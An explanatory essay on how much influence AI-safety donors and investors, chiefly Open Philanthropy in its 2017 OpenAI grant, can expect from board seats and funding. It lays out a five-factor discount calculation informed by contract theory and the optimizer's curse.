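# Discounting the Influence That Safety Funders Expect from Backing AI Companies

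## Safety funders, AI companies and the influence they were promised

Since the early 2010s, a small number of donors and investors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have put money into the companies building it, partly to gain a say in how those companies behave. A *safety funder* is a donor or investor who backs an AI company mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The *promised influence* is the say over the company's conduct that the funder expects in return for its money or support, whether under a contract or an informal understanding.

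Several of these bets disappointed the people who made them or watched them closely. That disappointment led to a rule of thumb that a safety funder should assume most of the promised influence will never take effect. The *influence discount* is the share of promised influence that a funder should expect to lose.

### The funders and their reasons

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, made the grant that most of the debate is about. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work on AI safety to 2015, seven years before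 ChatGPT was released.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups by 2023. They included DeepMind, a British AI laboratory that Google later bought, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. OpenAI (2018) named him among its new donors, but Semafor reported that he offered to pay for safety research there and in the end put no money in.

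Elon Musk belongs among these funders only for OpenAI's first years. He helped found it in 2015 and, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), put in $38 million. Musk later testified that he had wanted a nonprofit "counterpoint" to Google's profit-driven, closed-source work at DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It is harder to establish whether safety was his main reason than it is for Tallinn or Open Philanthropy.

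When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it explained why it would fund the development of a technology that worried it. Open Philanthropy (2017) counted only two organisations in industry, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution), were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on risk. It also argued that a funder with a role inside OpenAI could encourage safety research, help make it a respectable career, and respond to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

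Open Philanthropy added that it was generally willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. A funder who accepts long odds has already discounted the influence to some degree, so the dispute is over whether it discounted enough.

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care." If a company is going to raise funds anyway, he reasoned, it is better for some of its shareholders to worry about the consequences. This argument depends on influence as much as Open Philanthropy's does. If a concerned shareholder replaces an indifferent one but never changes what the company does, the only benefit is that the concerned shareholder may later spend the profits on safety.

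### The forms that influence takes

A seat on the board of directors is the most familiar form of influence. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, and can ask for information that outsiders can't see, but each director has only one vote. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, was one of the four remaining directors OpenAI listed after Musk left its board in February 2018.

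Shares usually carry votes in proportion to the holding, but companies can also sell nonvoting shares. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried donated to efforts against catastrophic risks, was one of Anthropic's largest early investors. It invested $500 million in nonvoting shares, which gave it no formal say over the company. After FTX collapsed, the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Some investors with a social purpose still hope that companies will listen to them if they own shares. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes how Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment arm of eBay's founder, called a contact at Anthropic to ask whether the company would like a shareholder who cared about its mission as well as its returns.

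A donor gets no shares but can attach conditions to the gift, such as restricting what the money is for, or can pay in instalments and stop if the recipient breaks its word. The donor's leverage shrinks with every payment, and after the last one a lawsuit may be the only recourse. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken a commitment to remain a nonprofit, but the jury found that he had waited too long to file.

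Conditions on a sale work similarly. A company's owners can refuse to sell until the buyer agrees, for example, to set up an ethics board or leave certain decisions with the existing managers. The owners have the most bargaining power just before they sign. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more independence and did not get it.

Under *nonprofit control*, a charity's board appoints and removes the directors of a for-profit company. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI this way before its 2025 restructuring, with nonprofit directors controlling a for-profit subsidiary. The funder does not hold this power, and relies on the charity's directors to put the mission first and on whoever chooses those directors to keep choosing people who will. A *public benefit corporation*, such as Anthropic, is a looser arrangement in which a for-profit company's directors must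 balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This legal form does not give a donor or a small shareholder any vote on how the directors balance the two.

Informal access is the easiest form of influence to grant and the hardest to measure. In 2017 Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. Tallinn met regularly with Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, while Amodei worked at OpenAI. When Musk gave up his board seat, OpenAI announced that he would continue to donate and advise. Such arrangements don't need a contract, so a company can let them lapse without breaching one.

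These forms differ in what happens when the company's managers disagree with the funder. *Decisive influence* works by a vote, a veto or a dismissal, against management's wishes if necessary. A woman who owns a house jointly with her brother has this kind of influence, because he cannot sell it without her signature. *Advisory influence* works by persuasion, hiring, agenda-setting or access, and lasts only as long as management is willing to listen. A friend who advises the brother may change his mind more often than the sister withholds her signature, but the friend cannot stop him from selling. Board seats can supply either kind of influence. A director who never casts a deciding vote may still get a safety team hired by raising the matter at every meeting.

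*Formal authority* is the legal right to decide, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. *Real authority* is control over what actually happens, and it may lie with whoever has the staff, money or information. Funders negotiate for formal authority because lawyers can write it down, but its value depends on how much real authority comes with it.

### The rule of thumb

Under the rule, a safety funder deciding whether to back an AI company should count only a small fraction of the influence the company offers. This reduces the expected benefit of the gift but not its cost, so even a moderate discount can reverse a decision.

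Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder is considering a $20 million gift and believes that the promised influence, if it took full effect, would do as much good as $50 million spent on the best alternative. At face value, the gift is a bargain. With an 80 per cent discount, the influence counts for $10 million, so the gift makes sense only if it brings at least $10 million of other benefits. Without other benefits, the break-even discount is 60 per cent. Defenders of the rule seldom say what number they mean by "small", and a number is hard to defend without asking where influence might be lost. The company may not grant it, or the funder may later lose it, lack the information to act on it, fail to use it, or see the result overturned.

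People drew the rule from experience rather than from a single paper, mostly in debate on the online forums of AI safety researchers and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Hoffman (2017) raised an early doubt in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suggesting that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from the deal. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) listed the safety money that had gone into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and asked what would have happened without it.

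In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days had to take him back. Soon afterwards, someone whose own job involved friendly relations with AI companies wrote in a forum post that safety advocates had staked tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade of goodwill on the belief that board seats would give them influence, and that they had been wrong. The author proposed outside pressure through open letters, investigations and closer government scrutiny. The post is weak support for a general rule because it relies on one crisis at one company and appeared while the reasons for the dismissal were still unclear.

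Stephen Fowler's 2024 argument concerns what a funder could have known in 2017, so it does not depend on how that crisis turned out. Fowler wrote that companies rarely turn down huge profits and power, so a funder should have expected from the start that the company would put capabilities ahead of safety. It follows that a funder should be suspicious of an altruistic-sounding commitment when breaking it later will be extremely profitable and nobody can do much to enforce it. Fowler concluded that the 2017 grant had been a serious mistake and that the people behind it should answer for it. Other forum members disputed this at length.

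Fowler's test is more useful than the verdict on the grant because it lets the discount vary. A company may give up little by keeping a promise to publish safety research, and a veto written into its charter has at least some legal force. Both deserve less suspicion than an unwritten understanding that the company will slow down when doing so becomes expensive. But the temptation to break a promise may be invisible when the promise is made, so a funder applying the test has to ask what the company would give up by keeping its promise if it became successful. In March 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory, and Microsoft, whose investment would reach $13 billion, had not yet invested anything.

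The influence discount reflects the chance that a funder's influence never takes effect. It differs from a time discount, by which people value a benefit less because it comes later. Someone who prefers $100 today to $100 next year is applying a time discount, even if the later payment is certain. The influence discount applies in full even to a vote due tomorrow, and delay matters only because a longer wait gives the funder more opportunities to lose the seat.

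The discount also doesn't settle whether the company does good, since a company can be beneficial or harmful however much influence the funder has. Open Philanthropy kept these questions apart in 2017. It thought that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. A heavy discount therefore weakens the main justification for that grant but not the lesser one. Assessing the lesser one requires estimating the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened had the funder not taken part. Tallinn maintains that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere. If so, his investments did little to speed the companies up, but a company that can easily replace an investor also has less reason to listen to one.

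### Main events

- 2010: DeepMind starts work in Britain; Tallinn later becomes an investor and a director.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 2015: Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces its $30 million grant, and Karnofsky joins OpenAI's board.
- February 2018: OpenAI announces Musk's departure from the board, citing a possible future conflict with Tesla's work on AI.
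- 2019: Microsoft makes its first investment in OpenAI, by the account of Fortune (2026).
- 2021: Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board; former OpenAI employees start Anthropic, and Tallinn leads its $124 million first round.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, then reinstates him after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft.
- 2024: Musk sues OpenAI and Altman.
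- 2025: OpenAI restructures; a nonprofit board with new members still controls it in April 2026, according to Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- 18 May 2026: A federal judge accepts the jury's finding that Musk sued too late.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading, and the company ends the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

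## How to calculate a discount on promised influence

A promise of influence can fail at five points before it changes what a company does. A funder can estimate the chance of getting past each point and multiply the five chances together. The product is the share of the promised influence the funder can expect, and the rest is the discount.

The multiplication suits decisive influence, which either prevails over management or doesn't. The probabilities in this table are invented, purely to illustrate the method.

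| Factor | What has to happen | Probability | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | The promise becomes a concrete right, such as a board seat | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Kept | The funder or an ally still holds the right when it matters | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Informed | The holder learns the facts in time | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Used | The holder acts | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Upheld | The action stands | 0.3 | 0.036 |

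Together, these numbers leave only 3.6 per cent of the promised influence, a discount of 96.4 per cent, although none of them looks disastrous alone. Even a funder who is 90 per cent confident at every step should expect to keep about 59 per cent of what the company promised.

DeepMind's talks with Google are mainly evidence about whether an owner grants a right it has promised. Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI is evidence about whether a funder keeps such a right, and OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is evidence about whether a board's action stands.

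Each factor is a conditional probability: it assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. "Upheld", for example, is the chance that an action stands, given that a well-informed holder of a real right has taken it. With these conditions, the multiplication is exact even if the factors influence one another. It goes wrong when someone leaves the conditions out. If half of all companies both grant a right and respect it, while the other half do neither, each step has a 50 per cent chance overall. Multiplying those two figures gives 25 per cent, but the right answer is 50 per cent, because any company that grants the right will also respect it. A sceptic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability, so it helps to ask at every step how much the earlier successes should raise the estimate.

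Small errors also compound. Lowering every probability in the table by 0.1 cuts the surviving share to 1.1 per cent, and raising every one by 0.1 lifts it to 9.1 per cent. That is an eightfold range, so the 3.6 per cent figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest factor. If the right were certain to be granted, the surviving share would rise only to 4.5 per cent, whereas doubling the chance that an action stands would raise it to 7.2 per cent. A funder who can ask for only one more concession should ask for one that protects the weakest factor.

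A veto should count as "used" when the threat of it changes a decision, such as when a chief executive drops a plan because a director would have blocked it. But a threat works only if people expect the action to stand, and a director who expects a reversal has less reason to act. A low chance of being upheld therefore tends to lower the chance of use.

### From the surviving share to a net value

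The surviving share is only one part of the decision. The full calculation is:

net value = (surviving share × D) + A − C

D is the good that the decisive influence would do if all of it took effect, A is the expected value of advisory influence, and C is the cost of seeking influence. D includes only the improvement over what would have happened without the decisive influence. For example, a veto over a reckless product launch adds nothing to D if the company would have cancelled the launch anyway.

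The earlier example was a $20 million gift for influence worth $50 million at full strength. If all of that influence is decisive and the table's probabilities apply, it is worth $1.8 million, so the gift needs another $18.2 million of benefit to break even. If every factor were 0.9 instead, the influence would be worth about $29.5 million, which exceeds the gift by about $9.5 million without counting any advice.

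Advisory influence needs its own term because its benefits accumulate from year to year. If a director persuades a company to hire a safety team in the first year, losing the seat in the fourth year doesn't undo the hiring. Suppose the advice is worth $4 million in the first year and its expected value falls by a quarter each year as management loses interest. Over four years it adds up to about $10.9 million, six times the value of the decisive influence. The gift still falls short by $7.3 million, but a calculation using only the five factors would have missed most of the benefit. Advisory influence is also easier to exaggerate than decisive influence, since a friendly company may have intended to hire the safety team anyway.

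The funder has to subtract the costs separately because a discount alone can never make the value negative. A funder who only multiplies an unlikely benefit by a very small number is still left with a small benefit, and may conclude that the gift is harmless. If the gift also lends the company credibility or helps it move faster, C is larger than the amount given and the arrangement can do harm.

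### High stakes and calm years

The five probabilities should describe the moments when the influence would matter most, not typical ones. When an AI company's value rises sharply, its promises become more expensive to keep. The rise usually also means that its systems have become more capable or more widely used, so more depends on whether the company keeps its promises.

Businesses use both courts and private sanctions, such as the loss of future trade, to hold each other to a bargain. In *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, the economist Benjamin Klein (1996) used the term *self-enforcing range* for the conditions under which the private sanctions are strong enough to keep a business relationship working. A change in the market can push the relationship outside that range. If breaking its word to a funder would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits, departures and lost trust, the company will keep a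 promise that costs it $5 million. But it has a strong financial reason to break the same promise once keeping it costs $5 billion.

An average taken over mostly calm years hides this. Suppose that one year in twenty is a high-stakes year, and that a company honours a funder's say in 95 per cent of calm years but only 20 per cent of high-stakes ones. Its overall record is 91 per cent. Suppose also that influence is worth one unit in a calm year and 100 units in a high-stakes year. Over a century, the 95 calm years offer 95 units and the five high-stakes years offer 500. The funder can expect to receive about 90 units from the calm years and 100 from the high-stakes years, or 32 per cent of the total. A funder who checked the company's last ten years would also have a 60 per cent chance of finding no high-stakes year among them.

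Klein's *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* describes a contract that followed this pattern. Fisher Body supplied car bodies to General Motors, and the arrangement worked well for more than five years. Then demand rose far more than either side had expected, and Fisher, by Klein's account, took advantage of General Motors' obligation to keep buying. Other economists dispute that history, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

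High stakes can also help a funder. A regulator who ignores a small laboratory may watch a trillion-dollar company closely, and breaking a promise may then do the company more harm. Conditioning on high stakes therefore means estimating each factor for the situation in which the company has become valuable, including any new source of enforcement, without assuming that every factor falls.

### Decisions that no contract covers

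Grossman and Hart (1986) explained in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* why a better contract would help a funder only up to a point. Real contracts are *incomplete* because it is too difficult or too expensive to list every decision that might arise and what each party should do about it. A contract can transfer specific rights, but the owner of an asset keeps the *residual rights of control*, which cover everything the contract leaves out. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of books and later wants another print run. If the contract has no clause about further runs, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more.

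Grossman and Hart built a model with two dates. At the first, the parties sign a contract and make investments that the contract can't specify in detail. At the second, they find out what has happened and can bargain over what to do next. Because bargaining costs nothing in the model, the extra print run goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs, whoever owns the press. Ownership determines how the parties divide the gain, which affects how much each was willing to invest at the start.

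A safety funder is in a weaker position than the publisher. The publisher can offer the printer a share of the profits from the new run, but a funder that wants an AI company to delay a product has no such profits to share and would have to use its own money to compensate the company. The more successful the company is, the more compensation it would require. Most of the people who would benefit from the delay are members of the public, who take no part in the bargaining.

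In 2017 a funder could ask for a board seat and regular meetings, but could hardly have written a clause about the release of ChatGPT. Whoever held the residual rights would decide that. A right to appoint or dismiss the people in charge covers decisions that nobody foresaw, so it is worth more than a long list of specific promises, provided that it lasts.

Timing further weakens the funder's position. *A Study in Property Rights* (Maloney, 2003), a set of university course notes, describes the *hold-up problem*, which arises when one party to a contract has to commit resources before the other, who can then exploit it. The danger grows with the delay between the two commitments and is greatest when the first party can't recover what it put in.

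A donation to an AI company fits this description almost perfectly. The donor pays early, cannot resell the gift, and may need the company to keep its promises many years later. An investor can sell the shares, but doing so gives up any votes. The threat to withhold later instalments also weakens as the company receives other money. Microsoft, for example, eventually invested more than 400 times as much in OpenAI as Open Philanthropy had granted. Hold-up mainly lowers the chances that a funder keeps a right and that its actions stand, since both often depend on the goodwill of people who no longer need the funder.

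### Authority without information

Someone can hold a right securely and still have little effect on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, attributed this gap between formal and real authority to information. In their model, a *principal*, such as a board, has the legal right to choose a project, and an *agent*, such as a chief executive, proposes one. A principal who knows the facts picks the project she prefers, but an uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal because choosing blindly could turn out worse.

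Let B be the value to the principal of her favourite project, E the probability that she is informed, and e the probability that the agent is. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how much of B she gets on average from the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of finding things out, she can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If a board is informed one time in five and its chief executive nine times in ten, the board can expect 0.56B when α is 0.5. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from proposals it approved without understanding them. If α is 0.1, the total drops to 0.27B, even though the board's legal powers are the same. When directors know little, the result depends heavily on whether management shares their goals.

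Aghion and Tirole identified several conditions that shift real authority to the agent. A principal with too many matters to oversee learns less about each, and an urgent decision leaves no time to investigate. Control also weakens when several superiors have to agree before they can intervene. Part-time directors of a fast-growing AI company are likely to face all of these conditions. As Aghion and Tirole remark, directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

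More formal power can mean less information. If the two sides want very different things, an agent in this model has a reason to keep quiet, because a principal who learns more is more likely to overrule him. An agent who can't be overruled shares more. A funder with a veto may therefore hear less than one who only gives advice, so a gain on "granted" can bring a loss on "informed". When the two sides' aims are close, a funder with a veto can instead hear more.

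The model also helps with the last two factors. Once a project is under way, a principal intervenes only if the project's harm exceeds the harm of stopping it. If dismissing a chief executive would wreck a large deal, a reasonable board will tolerate considerable misconduct before it acts. The agent can also leave. Aghion and Tirole note that a right to quit becomes important when the principal's choice would hurt the agent badly. A board may control a company's computers, trademarks and bank accounts, but it cannot force employees to stay. If most of them can take equivalent jobs elsewhere, they can make a lawful decision too damaging to sustain.

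### Why the most attractive offer is probably overrated

Even a funder who estimates all five factors without bias should expect disappointment, because of an effect that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. When a funder makes rough estimates of several opportunities and backs the one that scores highest, they tend to select both for real merit and for errors that raised its score.

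*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

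In the proof, the chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. Replacing that true value with the best option's true value can't increase the difference, and neither can then replacing the estimate with the best option's estimate. The result is the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero, so the average disappointment can't be less than zero.

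The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* corrects a simulation error that affected one set of results. With three options whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

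Errors that all the estimates share also weaken the curse. If a funder overrates board seats in general, its estimates for all the companies offering one rise together, and the mistake has less effect on which company ranks first. But the funder will still overestimate all of them, and a correction for selection won't remove that bias.

More seriously for safety funders, the curse favours options they understand poorly. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects. The true effects of all 30 came from the same distribution, but the estimates for half had errors four times as large as those for the other half. Someone who took the highest estimate chose one of the more uncertain projects 93 per cent of the time, and was usually wrong to do so. Influence over an AI company years ahead is extremely uncertain, so funders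 who choose this way will tend to overrate it relative to a grant whose results they can measure.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before looking at this particular offer. If both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the corrected estimate is:

posterior mean = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − m)

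Here m is the average surviving share for arrangements of this kind, and τ is the spread of the true shares around that average. The funder's estimate for the offer is x, and σ is the typical size of the error in such estimates. The fraction in brackets is the weight to give the funder's estimate. Statisticians call the adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls surprising estimates towards the average.

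Suppose that arrangements like this one deliver 5 per cent of the promised influence on average, with a spread of 5 percentage points, so m and τ are both 0.05. After studying the documents and meeting the founders, a funder estimates that 40 per cent of the promised influence will survive, with a typical error of 15 percentage points, so x is 0.40 and σ is 0.15. The weight is 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0225), or 0.1. The estimate exceeds the average by 0.35, and adding a tenth of that to the average gives a corrected share of 0.085, or 8.5 per cent.

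The result depends heavily on the ratio of τ to σ. If the true shares vary by 15 points rather than 5, the weight rises to one half and the corrected share becomes 22.5 per cent. The bell curve is also a crude choice, since a prior with these values assigns a 16 per cent chance to shares below zero, which are impossible.

People at Open Philanthropy knew about the optimizer's curse long before the OpenAI grant, as Coverage Critic (2019) pointed out. Karnofsky argued for the same kind of adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), and Dario Amodei wrote up the mathematics for him. Luke Muehlhauser, who later joined Open Philanthropy, introduced the subject in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) by imagining Karnofsky's response to an analysis that gave work on AI risk an astronomical value. But correcting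 for the curse in a particular grant requires numbers that nobody had in 2017.

### Counting each failure once

A funder can easily count the same evidence twice, once in the five factors and once in the prior. A funder might multiply 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.77 to get an initial estimate of 40 per cent, then shrink it towards a prior of 5 per cent to get 8.5 per cent. That prior already reflects past failures, including boards whose decisions did not stand. If the funder then cuts the last factor from 0.77 to 0.3 because of those same boards, the initial estimate falls to about 16 per cent and the corrected one to about 6 per cent, even though the funder has no new evidence.

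Titotal gives a similar warning about GiveWell, which recommends charities. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because that estimate rests largely on one experiment with suspiciously large results. Titotal thinks it would be a mistake to also apply a full correction for the optimizer's curse, since the 0.13 already allows for a lucky result.

A funder can avoid the problem by using each piece of evidence for only one purpose. If the history of other companies sets the prior, the five factors should reflect only what is particular to the new deal, such as its voting rules and who can remove the directors. If the history informs each of the factors instead, the funder shouldn't also shrink their product towards an average drawn from that history. Breaking the estimate into factors is usually more informative, because it lets a funder credit a real improvement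 on an earlier arrangement.

### Estimating a base rate from a few cases

Either approach needs a *base rate*, meaning how often promised influence survives across similar arrangements. Only a handful of cases involving safety funders and AI companies are well documented, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true survival rate were 63 per cent, three such promises would still all fail about one time in twenty. By that one-in-twenty standard, ruling out a survival rate of even 10 per cent would take 29 failures in a row.

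With so little data, the forecast depends mostly on the prior. Someone who starts by treating every survival rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after three failures, give the next promise a 20 per cent chance. The prior in the shrinkage example is much stronger. Fitted to a curve that stays between 0 and 1, it carries as much weight as 18 past cases with about one success among them. The same three failures would lower its forecast only from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent, so the first forecast would be nearly five times as high.

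GiveWell's essay gives an everyday example of this difficulty. The website BeerAdvocate ranked beers by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the average score of 3.66 out of 5, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three perfect scores rated about 3.97, and one with a hundred rated about 4.88. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred, and Karnofsky believed that an earlier change to this number had transformed the rankings. A funder who claims to know the base rate to within 5 percentage points is adding imaginary cases in the same way.

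Choosing which board seats to average is harder than choosing which beers to average, as BeerAdvocate did. Karnofsky described a similar problem when he asked whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. A donor's seat at a nonprofit laboratory resembles both other donors' seats on charity boards and minority investors' seats at fast-growing technology companies. These two groups may have very different records of influence, and the seat may move from the first group to the second when the laboratory starts selling a product.

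The known cases are not a fair sample either. Several involve the same company and some of the same people, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The public record also probably understates how well influence from the board works, because boardroom battles make headlines and the press doesn't hear about a chief executive who quietly drops a plan after a director objects.

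A few cases can still settle some questions without a reliable base rate. One reversed dismissal is enough to refute the belief that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive guarantees control. A detailed account of how a promise failed can also show which factor was responsible, so that a funder can check a new arrangement for the same weakness.

The table's lowest factor, the probability that an action stands, also has the least evidence. At the table's probabilities, ten promises would produce eight concrete rights, of which four would still be in the right hands when they mattered. Two or three of the holders would learn the facts in time, and about one would act. Ten arrangements would therefore yield roughly one observation of whether an action stands. A funder has to estimate that probability mainly by asking who could reverse the action and what they would lose by doing so.

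## What Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI bought, and how the seat weakened

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the OpenAI grant at the time, so readers can compare what it expected in 2017 with what was left of that six years later.

### The terms and the reasoning

Open Philanthropy (2017) committed $10 million a year to OpenAI for three years. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Good Ventures' record of the grant lists the same terms. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including research that made its systems more capable. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response. It gave up control over how its money was spent because it expected to gain more from having Karnofsky on the board.

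The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others in the field. Open Philanthropy cited its readiness to accept long odds. It also said that it usually avoided providing too large a share of any group's budget, but was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other substantial sources of income. That was prudent, but a recipient with plenty of other money loses little if the donor withdraws.

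Karnofsky planned to encourage whatever promising research he could find on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He also wanted intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might create, and a focus on high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre it also funded. Karnofsky could do all of this by persuasion, without a deciding vote.

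Two years later, Karnofsky's first two aims seemed to be on track. OpenAI (2019) described a staff of about 100 working in three main areas: capabilities, safety and policy. But OpenAI already employed researchers who cared about safety when he arrived, so it might have built those teams without him.

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of those researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and acknowledged that it relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations in industry. The relationships probably helped Karnofsky learn more about OpenAI than most outside directors do. They also made the funder's judgement of the deal less independent and put his board seat at risk if the Amodeis ever left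 to compete with OpenAI.

### The review and the missing terms

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. It would renew the grant only if OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or if Karnofsky's involvement was tangibly moving it in that direction.

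By April 2024, seven years after the announcement, Open Philanthropy had added no answers to its page about the grant, and no review has surfaced elsewhere. Open Philanthropy may have carried out the reviews privately, but without a public one, outsiders can't tell whether the partnership passed the funder's tests.

The published terms also do not specify how long Karnofsky's term would last, whether Open Philanthropy could choose his successor, who could remove him, or what would happen to the seat after the last payment. A private agreement may have covered these points, but neither side has made one public.

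Later accounts disagree about how long the board seat was meant to last. The day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages, and thought the seat had appeared permanent. A reader replied that the deal had covered only three years and had long since expired, but gave no source. Karnofsky himself said in 2023 that part of the grant had been about getting a seat "for a few years", which seems closer to the reader's account than to Loeber's.

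Karnofsky stayed for about eighteen months after the three years ended, although no second grant is publicly known, so the seat did not end automatically with the money. The most likely explanation is that the other directors were happy to keep him, which is a weaker basis for influence than a right to stay.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune backed Open Philanthropy, also described the original offer as relaxed. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he denied that Altman had been selling a board seat to close a deal. He paraphrased Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not", and added that young companies normally give seats to their major backers. He was recalling this years later, though he had reread some of the messages from the time and talked it over with Karnofsky.

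If Moskovitz is right, OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy the board seat willingly and would have managed without the grant. That makes it more likely that OpenAI was receptive to Karnofsky, but it also means Open Philanthropy had little to withhold if OpenAI became less receptive.

When a forum member asked how Open Philanthropy had used the seat, Moskovitz replied that he wasn't sure what he could share for legal reasons, and that it is "pretty tough" to establish counterfactual influence on any board. He described Karnofsky as "holding space" for safety and governance concerns and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. Counterfactual influence is hard to establish, because even a director may not know whether colleagues who already half shared his worry would have acted without him. But the first question for Open Philanthropy's reviews was whether the partnership had produced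 concrete differences, and Moskovitz, its main donor, did not name one in public. Outsiders have reason to credit the seat with some advisory influence, though not with any particular decision.

### A larger board and a much larger investor

Karnofsky's share of the votes changed whenever someone joined or left the board. At the end of 2017 he was one of six directors. Musk and Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer, had left by 20 February 2018, when OpenAI listed only four directors. Karnofsky then had a quarter of the votes for a few weeks, but by March 2019 his share was down to an eighth.

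| Date | Directors | Director with a past or present job at Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2017 | Altman, Greg Brockman, Clark, Karnofsky, Musk, Ilya Sutskever | Karnofsky, one vote in six |
| 11 March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Sutskever, Shivon Zilis | Karnofsky, one vote in eight |
| 13 July 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Helen Toner | Toner, one vote in six |

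The first and last rows follow Loeber's reconstruction, and the middle one is OpenAI's own list. OpenAI's tax filing for 2019 differs from the March list, naming Sue Yoon, who worked in technology, instead of Zilis.

In March 2019 OpenAI also set up a profit-making company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

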